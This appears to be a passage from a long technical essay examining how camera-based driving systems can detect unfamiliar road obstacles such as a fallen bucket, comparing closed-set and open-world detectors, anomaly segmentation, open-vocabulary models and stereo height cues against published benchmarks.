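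The SODA10M results also contain evidence against the sceptic. That RetinaNet has six classes, all of them people or vehicles, and fewer than a tenth of the CODA objects belong to them. Yet at an IoU of 0.5 it put boxes on 25.2% of the objects. Even if it found every object in its six classes, it must also have put boxes on at least 17% of the others. So a closed-set detector can put a box on an object outside its classes, such as a barrier or a cone, and give it the wrong label.

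Researchers often count it as a mistake when a detector reports an unknown object as a known class, and one standard measure, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is the number of such objects. A box with the wrong label can still make the car brake, but many of these boxes probably had low scores, since RetinaNet's recall fell from 11.9% to 5.4% when only the top ten boxes counted. Ordinary traffic in the scene may also have taken some of the ten places. A normal confidence threshold would remove a good part of the mislabelled boxes.

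### Leaving out the class, or adding "unknown"

On CODA, a region proposal network did little better than a complete detector, although it only has to separate objects from background and doesn't depend on a class list. The proposal network from Faster R-CNN scored 8.1% after training on SODA10M, against 6.8% for the complete detector, and 10.6% against 10.7% after training on BDD100K. It did worse than RetinaNet even though it could propose up to 1,000 boxes per image. The likely explanation is that it learns from the same labels, so it learns to treat a bucket that nobody marked as background, even without class names.

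ORE addresses this problem during training by treating high-scoring proposals that match no label as examples of "unknown" instead of background. It also uses a score called energy to tell known from unknown. On CODA, its overall recall was 8.3%, against 6.8% for Faster R-CNN trained on the same images. Its average recall for novel objects that it reported as unknown was 3.4%, or 7.6% at an IoU of 0.5. For the common classes, its recall was 18.5%, lower than Faster R-CNN's 23.9%. These results may overstate ORE's performance because, according to the appendix, Li, Chen and colleagues used CODA itself to set the energy scores.

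Newer detectors with an "unknown" output do better, but how much better depends heavily on the test. On one benchmark, *NEST* (2026) reports a recall of 42.5% for unknown objects, compared with 14.4% for an earlier detector. On another, recall rose only from 28.7% to 29.8%. Part of the improvement came from using more of the 100 allowed boxes for unknown objects, but with equal numbers of such boxes the new detector still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects. These are standard benchmarks for this kind of detector and don't include CODA.

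The detector from Xiao and colleagues achieved an average recall of 76.6% on CODA's unusual objects, compared with 5.3% for ORE and 4.0% for Faster R-CNN. The final network is a closed-set detector that distinguishes seven common classes and groups the other 22 categories together. It was first trained on about 1.7 million labelled images from Objects365, the collection with a bucket class, and its training data also included 100 images from CODA. A second network, trained on pairs of images and text, supplied extra boxes on depth and surface maps. Without these maps, recall was 55.7%.

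After this training, many of the test objects were no longer unknown, so comparing the 76.6% with the 12.8% from 2022 does not measure progress in finding unknown objects. The result is better evidence of what broad labels can achieve, although the network was also larger and more modern than those in the original test.

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent successor to CODA, separates known objects from unknown ones. It labels 6,597 unusual objects and 13,164 ordinary ones, in 206 classes altogether, across 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Camera detectors trained on the ten nuScenes classes had an average recall of up to 45% for those classes in nuScenes scenes, and 0.00% for all other classes.

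Much of that zero follows from the scoring rules, so it supports the sceptic less than it seems to. A box counted only if its label was also close in meaning to the correct name. A detector without the word "bucket" scores nothing for drawing a perfect box around a bucket and labelling it "traffic cone". Detectors that accept classes as free text, which can in principle name anything, still found only about 1 to 10% of the unseen kinds. The benchmark shows that naming unfamiliar objects remains hard, but it provides little evidence of how often a closed-set detector would give a car some reason to slow down.

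### What a class for small debris buys

If missing labels are the problem, the obvious remedy is to add them. In *RoLID-11K*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this for litter in dashcam video. They recorded drives in Lincolnshire, England, reduced the 4K video to 1920 × 1080 pixels, and drew boxes around every visible piece of litter in 11,565 images. Every box has the same label, "litter". The training set has 14,645 labelled objects and the test set has 4,189.

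More than 80% of the objects are small by the 32 × 32 pixel standard. The most common sizes correspond to squares about 16 to 25 pixels wide. In images from the two-megapixel camera described earlier, a bucket covers that many pixels at roughly 31 to 49 m, about the distance needed to stop from 60 to 77 km/h. The scores are average precision, as they were for the truck recordings.

| Detector | Image size during the test | At IoU 0.5 | Averaged over IoU 0.5–0.95 |
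|---|---|---|---|
| CO-DETR | 800 × 1333 | 79.2% | 32.1% |
| DINO | 800 × 1333 | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| DEIMv2 | 640 × 640 | 74.3% | 27.8% |
| RT-DETR | 640 × 640 | 73.9% | 28.9% |
| DiffusionDet | 800 × 1333 | 67.0% | 24.5% |
| YOLOv11, the best of five small YOLO models | 640 × 640 | 52.1% | 18.3% |

When trained on labelled examples, current detectors find a good share of objects that are small, irregular and half-hidden in grass. They are again much better at drawing a rough box around an object than a tight one, as the large gap between the two columns shows.

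Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker YOLO results partly to low image resolution. At 640 pixels across, a piece of litter 16 pixels wide shrinks to about 5. But RT-DETR and DEIMv2 scored more than 20 points higher at an IoU of 0.5 with images of the same size, so resolution doesn't explain the gap between the detectors. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either. A version of DEIMv2 with 3.5 million parameters scored 71.8%, while the best YOLOv12, with 26.3 million, scored 56.8%. The detector's design and the way it trains matter a great deal, as they did in the long-distance truck recordings. The small DEIMv2 was slower, though, taking 8.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, compared with about 2 for the YOLO model.

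The results are less informative about a bucket in the lane, because most of the litter lies on the left-hand verge, against grass instead of asphalt. Wu and colleagues also removed every frame without litter, so the test can't show how often a detector would report litter on a clean road. They did find that the more accurate detectors sometimes falsely reported litter on textured patches of roadside. Such errors are a nuisance when mapping litter, but they could make a car brake unnecessarily.

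A detector also needs more than a token number of examples of each class. Li, Chen and colleagues tested two methods designed to learn from very few images, using one labelled example for each of CODA's 34 classes. The better method reached an average recall of 6.7%.

### Collecting the missing examples

Fleets of cars record far more video than people can watch, so companies need software that picks out the useful parts. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) proposed a system that scores how unusual a situation is. It can run in the car to give warnings, or afterwards on recordings to select scenes for storage and retraining. People label the selected scenes, engineers retrain and test the network, and the cars receive the new version. Engineers call this process fleet data mining. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) presents a loop of this kind,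 in which models that can search for objects by description help select the data.

A detector that misses buckets cannot pick out clips of buckets, so the signal has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a driver who suddenly swerves, from lidar, or from two networks whose outputs differ. The CODA search is one example. It spared people from looking at nearly 90% of the ONCE scenes, but its boxes had an average recall of only 5.1% against the final labels, so people still had to draw most of the boxes.

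Xia and colleagues instead used a large model trained on images and text to search for unusual objects, partly because lidar misses things such as cables lying on the road. The model named the objects correctly in about 90% of cases, and people checked every stage. It still had difficulty with open manholes and fallen wires. Even a good search tool will miss some objects, probably including a disproportionate share of the hard ones.

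Synthetic images can show many buckets in many places without anyone having to find real examples. Software can place a 3D model in a simulated street or paste a picture into a photograph of a real one, and it produces the correct label automatically. Bogdoll and colleagues describe the weaknesses of several such datasets. StreetHazards has 250 different objects in a simulated town, but most are in places where they would not matter to a driver. In WD-Pascal, which pastes animals into street photographs, some animals are incomplete or the wrong size. If the lighting or the edges of the pasted objects are slightly off, a network may learn to detect the pasting, which does not help on a real road.

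Image generators can blend objects into a scene more smoothly. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used one to add a wide variety of unusual objects to real road images, and detectors that accept free-text classes missed some of them. Whether a detector missed an object depended strongly on where the object was and much less on what it was. If the same holds for training, varying the bucket's position in the image would help more than only adding more kinds of bucket.

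### A list without an end

However long the collecting goes on, some kinds of object will be missing. Statisticians have a simple estimate for this, known as Good–Turing. If a fleet has recorded *N* objects on the road, and *N*₁ kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a kind not yet recorded is about

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 objects, including 300 kinds that appeared only once, about 3% of the next objects it records should be of new kinds. More driving lowers this share slowly, because each new kind initially adds to the count of kinds seen once. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble past ones, which is no longer true when a new product appears or the fleet enters a new country.

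The number of kinds of object depends on how finely people divide them. Li, Chen and colleagues used 34 classes for their 1,500 scenes, and Xia and colleagues used 206 for 2,000. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines difficult cases by how they relate to the training data, and separates new kinds of object from familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. A bucket lying on its side in wet snow may be unlike any training example, even if buckets are on the class list.

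A detector doesn't need a separate class for every kind of object. Engineers can put buckets, ladders, tyre pieces and planks into one class called "debris" and hope that the network learns what they have in common, which is a compact shape with clear edges on what should be bare asphalt. Such a class could cover kinds of object that nobody labelled, just as "car" covers next year's models. But "debris" is harder to learn than "car" because its members look so different from one another.

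The litter results show that a network can learn a class with very mixed members, and the 76.6% on CODA also suggests this. In both cases, however, most of the test objects were of the same kinds as those in the training data. A cleaner experiment would leave every bucket out of the "debris" training examples and then test on buckets. Until someone does this on a large scale, the more direct evidence that a network can respond to kinds of object it has no class for comes from the six-class detector, which boxed at least 17% of CODA's unfamiliar objects, a rate much too low to rely on.

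The labelling also has to be consistent. If one person marks a bucket as debris and another leaves a similar one unmarked, training raises the detector's debris score for the first and lowers it for the second. Carmakers who add a debris class must therefore also label the debris in their old images, or at least exclude it from the training loss.

Detectors regularly put boxes on objects from classes they were not trained on, but this helps a driver little if the confidence score is too low to pass the threshold. A closed-set detector with no suitable class might report the bucket on one street and miss it on the next, so a careful engineer would want another part of the driving stack to detect it as well.

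## Detecting an unknown object by its appearance

A detector can leave the bucket out of its output, but a semantic segmentation network has to label every pixel, including the bucket's. It chooses each label by computing how well each class fits, so the bucket may stand out as a patch that no class fits well. Marking such patches is called anomaly segmentation. If it works well enough, a camera-only car can report the bucket without having a class for it, and the sceptic is wrong to assume that nothing else in the driving stack does so.

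### Doubt in an ordinary network

For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability. Another is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The energy score works on the logits directly and is high when all of them are low:

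$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

With each of these scores, a higher value makes the pixel more suspicious. Here they are for an invented network with four classes (road, pavement, car and person, in that order):

| Pixel | Logits | Probability of "road" | 1 − highest probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 10, 4, 2, 1 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.02 | −10.0 |
| Bucket, network undecided | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.54 | 1.25 | −2.8 |
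| Bucket, network certain | 3, −3, −5, −6 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.02 | −3.0 |

When the network is undecided, all the scores rise. In the last row, every logit is 7 lower than for asphalt, so the pixel is only a weak match for "road". But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are unchanged, so the network still labels the bucket "road" with 99.7% probability. The highest probability and the entropy are therefore the same as for asphalt. Energy still distinguishes the bucket from asphalt, but no score computed from the logits could do so if both produced the same logits.

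Ordinary training does little to prevent this false certainty. It rewards high probabilities for the right labels on known objects. Cityscapes marks pixels that fit no class as "void", and training usually skips them, so it doesn't penalise confident wrong labels there. An unfamiliar texture can also activate the network's internal features more strongly than anything in the training images did, which widens the gaps between logits. With two classes, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the higher probability from 95% to 99.8%. The wrong label is quite likely to be "road", because the network also uses the surroundings to classify each pixel, and a bucket in the lane has asphalt on all sides.

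Some methods compare several outputs for the same image. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. A common score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs. Suppose one run gives "road" 90% and "car" 10%, and another gives the reverse. The averaged probabilities are 50% each, with an entropy of 0.693. Each run has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is 0.368. The score would be 0 if both runs had given each class 50%, or if both had given "road" 100%.

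### Stand-ins, repainted roads and unclaimed pixels

Engineers can also train a network to be uncertain about objects outside its classes, an approach called outlier exposure. They take pictures of all sorts of things from a general collection such as COCO, leave out anything that belongs to a driving class, and use the rest as stand-ins for the unknown. Often they paste the stand-ins into street scenes. One version, maximised entropy, trains with the loss

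$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{out}}$$

where *L*<sub>in</sub> is the usual classification loss on street images and λ sets the balance. *L*<sub>out</sub> is the average of −ln *p* over all classes, computed on the stand-ins. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, a network that gives a stand-in 99% "road" and divides the rest evenly has an *L*<sub>out</sub> of 7.10. Equal probabilities for all classes bring it down to its minimum, 2.94. On the road, the software uses the entropy as the anomaly score. None of the stand-ins has to be a bucket, provided that what the network learns from a teddy bear or a suitcase carries over.

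Image resynthesis uses the wrong label to reveal the object. A second network generates a new street image from the first network's labels alone. If the first network labelled the bucket "road", the new image shows asphalt in its place, and software can detect the bucket by comparing the new image with the original. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a white bucket at 220 differs from generated asphalt at 110 by 110, whereas a slightly darker patch of real asphalt might differ by 10. A grey bucket might also differ by only 10, so these methods train another network to identify differences that indicate an object. A related method, road inpainting, erases one piece of road at a time, fills the gap to match its surroundings and compares the result with the original.

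Newer segmentation networks divide the image using candidate masks, often about 100. Each mask has a degree of membership for every pixel and a probability for every class. To calculate a class's response at a pixel, the network multiplies each mask's membership at that pixel by the mask's probability for that class, then adds up the results. Unlike softmax probabilities, the responses for all classes don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have a low response for every class.

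Mask2Anomaly scores each pixel as 1 minus its highest response to any known class. An asphalt pixel with a membership of 0.98 in a mask that is "road" with 99% probability has a response of 0.97 and a score of 0.03. A bucket pixel with a membership of only 0.1 in the road mask, and no better match elsewhere, scores about 0.9. RbA, a similar method, measures how poorly a pixel fits the known classes taken together. Both methods can still miss the bucket if the road mask extends across it.

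### The first results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues published the images of their 2021 benchmark but kept the labels private so that such methods could be compared fairly. The 100 images in the anomaly track come from the web and show 26 types of anomaly. For the obstacle track, researchers placed 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Germany and Switzerland. That track's 327 images contain 388 separate obstacle regions. Another 85 images, taken at night or in bad weather, were not part of the first comparison.

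The benchmark scores pixels and objects separately. The main pixel measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AuPRC). Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to an obstacle, and the curve shows how it changes as the threshold drops and recall rises. The second pixel measure, FPR95, is the share of clear-road pixels that a method wrongly marks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

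The object measures group adjoining marked pixels into regions. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the marked area exceeds a threshold, and a marked region counts as false if too little of it lies on a real obstacle. The overlap measure does not penalise a method for covering two neighbouring obstacles with one region, since a car has to avoid both. The table uses a threshold of 25%, the most lenient in the benchmark.

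| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 133 | 1,494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7% | 50.6% | 37 | 2,782 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 102 | 743 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 309 | 580 |
| SynBoost (resynthesis plus softmax scores) | 70.3% | 3.1% | 255 | 352 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 252 | 151 |

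The softmax score found about a third of the obstacles and produced more than four false regions per image. Training with stand-ins for unknown objects improved the results most. Maximised entropy, which uses this training, found 65% of the obstacles and produced about one false region for every two images. The anomaly track was harder in one respect, because the same method had to wrongly mark 15% of the normal pixels as anomalous to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

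Even for a detector with an FPR95 of 0.8%, almost three quarters of the pixels marked as obstacle at that threshold are actually road, because clear road takes up 39% of the average image and obstacles only 0.12%. In a two-megapixel image, 0.8% of the road is about 6,500 pixels, while obstacles cover about 2,500.

The object counts also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a car. By default, the benchmark uses the correct labels of the test images to set each method's threshold at the best balance of precision and recall, whereas a car needs a threshold that engineers fixed in advance.

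On the same graphics card, maximised entropy took 1.07 seconds per image, about as long as plain softmax, while Monte Carlo dropout took nearly 20 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 32 m in 1.07 seconds. These times come from research software on older hardware, so the ratios between them are more informative than the absolute values. Outlier exposure changes the training and adds almost no computation while the car is driving.

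### How far away a bucket looks like the average test obstacle

Obstacles in the road-obstacle track fill 0.10% of the image on average. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, the images have 1920 × 1080 pixels, so the average obstacle covers about 2,070 pixels. With the 2,300-pixel focal length used earlier, the five-gallon bucket covers that many pixels at about 17 m. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the bucket by braking alone once the bucket looks as large as the average test obstacle.

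At 23 m, the bucket fills about 0.05% of the image. At 90 m, the distance needed to stop from 108 km/h, it fills 0.0035%, less than 1/25 of the average.

The 17 m figure depends on the camera, and would be 11 m with a wide-angle lens whose focal length is 1,500 pixels. The average size is also a poor guide to the typical obstacle, because the standard deviation is 0.25%, two and a half times the mean, which suggests many small obstacles and a few very large ones. The smallest cover around 50 pixels, as a bucket would at 108 m, so the benchmark does test objects as small as a distant bucket. However, its overall scores don't show how well a method finds them.

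The pixel scores are especially uninformative about small objects. One obstacle that fills 1% of the image counts as much as nearly 290 buckets at 90 m, so a method can miss all the small ones and still have a high AuPRC. The object counts weight every obstacle equally, so they are the better guide for the bucket. But Chan and colleagues found that all the methods had more trouble with smaller obstacles, so 65% is probably too optimistic for a bucket at motorway distances.

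### A detector trained on painted-in objects

Outlier exposure can also work for detectors, which otherwise learn to treat unlabelled things as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street. The list has 90 entries, including penguins, sofas, crates and tyres, but no bucket. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to add these objects to real street photographs, either in place of a car or other known object, or on empty road.

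The generator sometimes painted nothing, or replaced a car with another car. To catch these errors, the researchers used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt. It also tightened the boxes around successfully painted objects. The researchers restored the original image where the detector found only another car, and removed the box where it found nothing. The resulting training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 ordinary objects and 15,604 painted ones. They used it to train standard detectors with one extra class for everything on the unusual list.

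The tests used real photographs. The ordinary detector in the table has the same known classes but no extra class, and its boxes count regardless of their label.

| Test images | Ordinary detector: recall | False boxes | With painted objects: recall | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road obstacles | 25.5% | 144 | 85.2% | 471 |
| Lost and Found | 28.7% | 3,932 | 64.6% | 2,565 |
| Road anomalies, from the web | 60.9% | 6,772 | 57.3% | 1,222 |

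The detector with the extra class found 474 of 557 road obstacles, without a separate component to search the rest of the image for anomalies. The sceptic's third premise is therefore false as a claim about what camera systems can do. But the detector also drew 471 false boxes, about one for every obstacle it found, so it is still far from reliable enough for a planner to act on every detection.

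Twenty of the 90 kinds of object painted into the training images also appear in the test images, so the detector might have memorised them. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 kinds and trained again, average precision fell from 48.7% to 47.2% on the road obstacles and from 32.0% to 30.5% on Lost and Found. Removing 20 kinds that were not in the test images instead lowered the scores to 48.3% and 31.5%. Most of the detector's ability therefore did not depend on having seen the same kind of object painted into a street. This test is close to leaving buckets out of a "debris" class and then testing on buckets. However, the detector started from a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which may already have included some of the removed kinds.

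In the same study, leaving 2,741 painted objects in the training images without boxes lowered average precision on the web images from 26.0% to 20.0%. Loose boxes did more harm. The score on the road obstacles was 1.3% with the original boxes and 46.9% after they were tightened. A carmaker that adds a class for unknown objects therefore gains very little if the labels are careless.

Adding the extra class made the detector worse at detecting ordinary traffic. Average precision for the known classes fell from 40.8% to 38.8%, and for bicycles from 35.8% to 32.3%, partly because the generator had painted over many of the bicycles in the training images. When trained with only a quarter of the painted objects, the detector kept nearly all of its performance on known classes and still scored 46.4% on the road obstacles.

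The three detectors in the study still did worse on small road obstacles, with an average precision of 39–47%, compared with 70–76% for medium-sized ones. The bucket counts as small beyond about 24 m. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring of box positions, which penalises small objects more.

### A general model that looks only for road

A different approach starts with a general segmentation model, a large model that has already learned to outline almost anything in an image. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses one such model, SAM 2, without training it further on roads or obstacles. Since an unknown object can't be specified in advance, the method has SAM 2 outline the road and treats gaps in the outlined area as possible unknown objects.

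The software marks three points low in the image as road and two points high up as not road, and gives the model a box around the bottom 70% of the image. For each pixel *i*, SAM 2 returns a logit ℓ for "road", and the anomaly score is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_i}}$$

A logit of 5 gives a score of 0.007, and a logit of −3 gives 0.95. AuPRC depended heavily on the instructions. On videos of real street obstacles, it was 7% with a single point, 19% with all five points and 93% with the box added.

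Despite the 93%, the first version was almost useless for finding separate objects. Its object-level F1 score, which accounts for both missed obstacles and false regions, was only 2.9%. The car's own bonnet and many specks on the road produced false regions. Each speck covered few pixels but counted as a whole false object. Deleting all regions under 200 pixels raised the F1 to 23.0%.

The last step uses Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates relative distance from a single image. The software compares the median depth inside each suspicious region with that of a ring of road around it, and deletes the region if the two are nearly equal. This step removes flat things such as manhole covers and painted markings. It raised the F1 score to 33.7%, but added less than one percentage point on Lost and Found, where the software had wrongly flagged fewer flat things.

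On the road-obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the method achieved an AuPRC of 51.3% and an F1 score of 43.2%. The best of the methods that Varghese and colleagues chose for comparison had an F1 score of 9.4%, but none of those had trained with outliers. Maximised entropy had already reached an AuPRC of 85.1% and an F1 score of 54.2% in 2021. The newer method's results show how much a general model can do without driving-specific training, but they do not show that such training has become unnecessary.

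### Searching for "debris" by name

An open-vocabulary network accepts class names as text, so an engineer can type "bucket", or "debris" to cover objects nobody anticipated. Ilyas and colleagues tested one such network, Grounding DINO, on the road obstacles. Without any special training, its average precision was 48.3%, about the same as that of a smaller detector trained on painted objects. Training Grounding DINO on the same painted objects raised its average precision to 54.3%.

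Results are much more mixed on *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that inserts about 670 three-dimensional models, including guitars, kegs and wooden crates, into real driving videos from Waymo. Each object stays in one place while the car drives past, and the software renders it from the correct angle for each of five cameras. The benchmark contains 21,300 images with 53,452 labelled views of unknown objects.

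The main measure, panoptic quality, multiplies a score for finding the right objects by a score for how well their outlines fit. The table gives results for the first of two object collections. Another method, PoDS, has a separate part of the network for unknown objects.

| Method | Type | Quality on known classes | Quality on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoDS | Trained to find unknowns | 45.1% | 34.6% |
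| RbA | Trained to find unknowns | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Trained to find unknowns | 46.9% | 27.5% |
| ODISE | Open-vocabulary | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenWorldSAM | Open-vocabulary | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| EOV-Seg | Open-vocabulary | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| MAFT+ | Open-vocabulary | 23.6% | 0.1% |

PoDS scored 79.8% for its outlines but only 43.4% for finding objects, so the difficulty lies in noticing the object at all.

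Most of the open-vocabulary networks failed almost completely, although their prompts included "debris", "obstacle" and "lost cargo". Mohan and colleagues explain that several of these networks first discard regions they don't classify as a familiar kind of object, then compare the remaining regions with the text. A bucket can therefore be discarded before it is compared with the word "debris". The successful version of ODISE was trained on image captions instead of a fixed list of labels, which probably broadened the range of things it treats as objects. OpenWorldSAM has a different problem, because it searches directly for what the text describes, and "debris" describes no particular shape.

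Even ODISE depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. It scored 7.7% for quality on unknown objects with the prompt "unknown object", 23.3% with four phrases such as "road hazard" and "fallen object", and 30.9% with all ten phrases. An engineer can choose words that work for the objects in a test but can't check them against every object on the road.

An open-vocabulary network in a car also has to process images as fast as the camera supplies them. The text adds little computation, since the software can encode a fixed prompt in advance, but networks built on large image models need a lot of computing power. At 108 km/h, the car travels 3 m during every extra tenth of a second of processing. EOV-Seg, which is designed for speed, scored below 1% on unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues avoid the speed problem by using Grounding DINO to prepare the training images, so that the detector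 in the car can be an ordinary one without text input. Large vision-language models, which can describe a whole scene, are similarly useful for searching recordings, and Xia and colleagues used them this way for OpenAD.

WayPOP's objects are mostly larger than the bucket. In the first collection, the median longest side is 87 cm, and only about a tenth of the objects measure 35 cm or less. The benchmark also places smaller objects nearer the car than larger ones, so it provides little evidence about detecting small objects at a distance.

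Because its images are artificial, the networks may be detecting the editing rather than the object. Mohan and colleagues tested this by making the insertion more realistic in steps, adjusting the light, the way other things hide the object, and the colours. With all these adjustments, RbA's quality on unknown objects was 29.9%, about 8 points lower than with the crudest insertion. Mask2Anomaly's was 24.3%, a drop of 14 points. Results for known classes hardly changed. Visible traces of editing had probably helped both methods. Some traces may remain, in which case even the lower scores are too high. This problem doesn't affect the painted-object detector's results because its test images were real.

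### Small regions and brief detections

Many of these methods delete small marked regions to reduce noise. For the two-megapixel camera and the bucket, the usual limits have drastic consequences:

| Where the limit applies | Smallest region kept | Bucket disappears beyond | Highest speed at which braking still suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, default for obstacles | 50 pixels | 108 m | 119 km/h |
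| SAM 2 with depth; RbA in WayPOP | 200 pixels | 54 m | 82 km/h |
| Mask2Anomaly in WayPOP | 1,024 pixels | 24 m | 51 km/h |

These distances assume that the method marks every pixel of the bucket and works on the full-size image. If it marks only half the pixels, the distances shrink by about 30%. Engineers can lower the limits, but more specks will remain. On a validation set, RbA did best with a limit of 200 pixels at its chosen threshold. Lowering the limit to 100 reduced its quality on unknown objects from 22.7% to 21.1%.

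Confirming a detection over several images is another way to remove specks, but the software must match detections of the same object. Tracking by overlap often fails because the outlines may barely overlap. In WayPOP's front-camera videos, the median overlap between an unknown object's outlines in neighbouring images was only 15%. Even with perfect outlines, a leading tracker scored 59.9% for keeping the identities of unknown objects consistent. Accounting for the car's motion and treating the objects as stationary raised the score to 68.4%. A bucket in the lane stands still, so a driving system can use the same method, as long as it doesn't assume that every unknown object is stationary.

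### What looks like an obstacle

All appearance methods can mistake an unusual-looking part of the road for an obstacle. A sharp shadow has a clear outline, and a fresh asphalt patch is darker than its surroundings. Varghese and colleagues found false detections at shadow edges, lane markings, manhole covers and rough asphalt. Methods that learn the statistics of normal roads are especially prone to this error on unfamiliar surfaces. One of them, learned embedding density, found 243 of the 388 obstacles in the 2021 test but also produced 10,972 false regions, about 34 per image.

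Wet asphalt will probably cause similar trouble, because it reflects headlamps, sky and buildings. A network that repaints the road from its labels would paint dry, evenly lit asphalt, so the comparison would mark the reflections as differences. Training with more kinds of road and weather helps. Ilyas and colleagues saw a benefit from better-matched scenes when they added Cityscapes street images, which come from the same country and camera setup as Lost and Found. Two of their three detectors scored 3 to 4 points higher on Lost and Found, while the third got slightly worse.

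Paper and leaves pose a different problem. A network that marks a sheet of newspaper as an unknown object has interpreted the image correctly, and the detection may even improve its score on an anomaly benchmark. It is a false positive only for driving, because the car can safely roll over the paper. Training on more examples of normal asphalt won't fix this, but training on examples of harmless litter might.

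Waiting until a detection appears in several images removes errors that flicker, but a patch or a tree's shadow stays in the same place on the road, as a bucket does. The planner would keep receiving reports of an obstacle and might brake for it. Raising the detection threshold suppresses some of these false reports, but also the weakest reports of real obstacles, which often come from small or distant objects. Height is a more useful clue, since a patch, a shadow and a wet leaf have almost none and a bucket is 37 cm tall.

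## Detecting an obstacle by its shape

Two cameras mounted side by side can measure the bucket's height without any information about what buckets look like. If they can do this far enough ahead, a camera-driven car can report the bucket even when its detector has no class for buckets, and the sceptic's third premise is false for that car.

### Height from two cameras

A point on the road appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images. This shift, the disparity, is

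$$d = \frac{f \cdot B}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *Z* the distance to the point. Pinggera and colleagues, whose 2,300-pixel focal length served for the earlier examples, mounted their cameras 21 cm apart. A point 20 m away therefore has a disparity of 24 pixels, and a point 100 m away one of 4.8 pixels.

Now take the line of sight that just grazes the top edge of an object of height *h*. If the cameras are at height *H* above a flat road, the line continues past the object and meets the road at distance

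$$Z' = \frac{Z \cdot H}{H - h}$$

In the image, the top edge of the object and this piece of road lie next to each other, but their disparities differ by

$$\Delta d = \frac{fB}{Z} - \frac{fB}{Z'} = \frac{f \cdot B \cdot h}{Z \cdot H}$$

Assuming the cameras are 1.2 m high, the difference is about 1.0 pixel for an object 5 cm high at 20 m and 1.5 pixels for the bucket at 100 m. Asphalt patches and shadows produce no such difference.

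The formula also shows that the difference equals the object's height in the image multiplied by *B*/*H*, here 0.175. These are the values at the last moment when braking still prevents a collision:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Bucket | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 6.5 pixels | 3.4 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 1.2 | 0.6 |

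Software can often match two images to a fraction of a pixel, so the bucket's height is in principle measurable even at motorway distances. But at 127 m the bucket is only about 5 pixels wide, which leaves little to match. A plank 5 cm high and 50 cm wide at 20 m spans nearly 60 pixels, and averaging over them removes much more of the noise. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel also changes the distance estimate by 5 m at 100 m, compared with 20 cm at 20 m.

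A car with one forward camera can get a similar cue from its own motion. At 108 km/h it travels 15 m in half a second. If a point on the rim of a bucket 100 m away and a point on the road behind it start at the same height in the image, they are 1.2 pixels apart after those 15 m, compared with the 1.5 pixels that the stereo pair provides immediately. The software has to know the car's motion precisely, and waiting half a second leaves 15 m less for stopping.

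### Two planes for every patch

For each small patch of the image, the software in *Lost and Found* fits one plane that lies roughly flat, like a road, and another that stands roughly upright, like the side of an obstacle. The first may tilt by up to 25° from its reference orientation and the second by up to 45°. Each plane predicts where the patch's pixels should appear in the other camera's image, and the differences in brightness show how good the prediction is. The software reports an obstacle if

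$$\ln p_{\text{obstacle}} - \ln p_{\text{free}} > \ln \gamma$$

where the two *p* values measure how well each plane explains the images, and γ is a threshold that engineers choose. It makes no decision where the patch has too little texture, which could easily happen in the middle of a smooth white bucket. The bucket's edges would still give it something to match.

The software tests each patch separately, so it doesn't need a model of the whole road. An older method first estimates the road surface and then searches for things standing on it. It produced large numbers of false detections wherever the estimate was wrong. In a scene where the road bent twice, only the plane test found a tyre. That scene also contained the square timber that every method missed.

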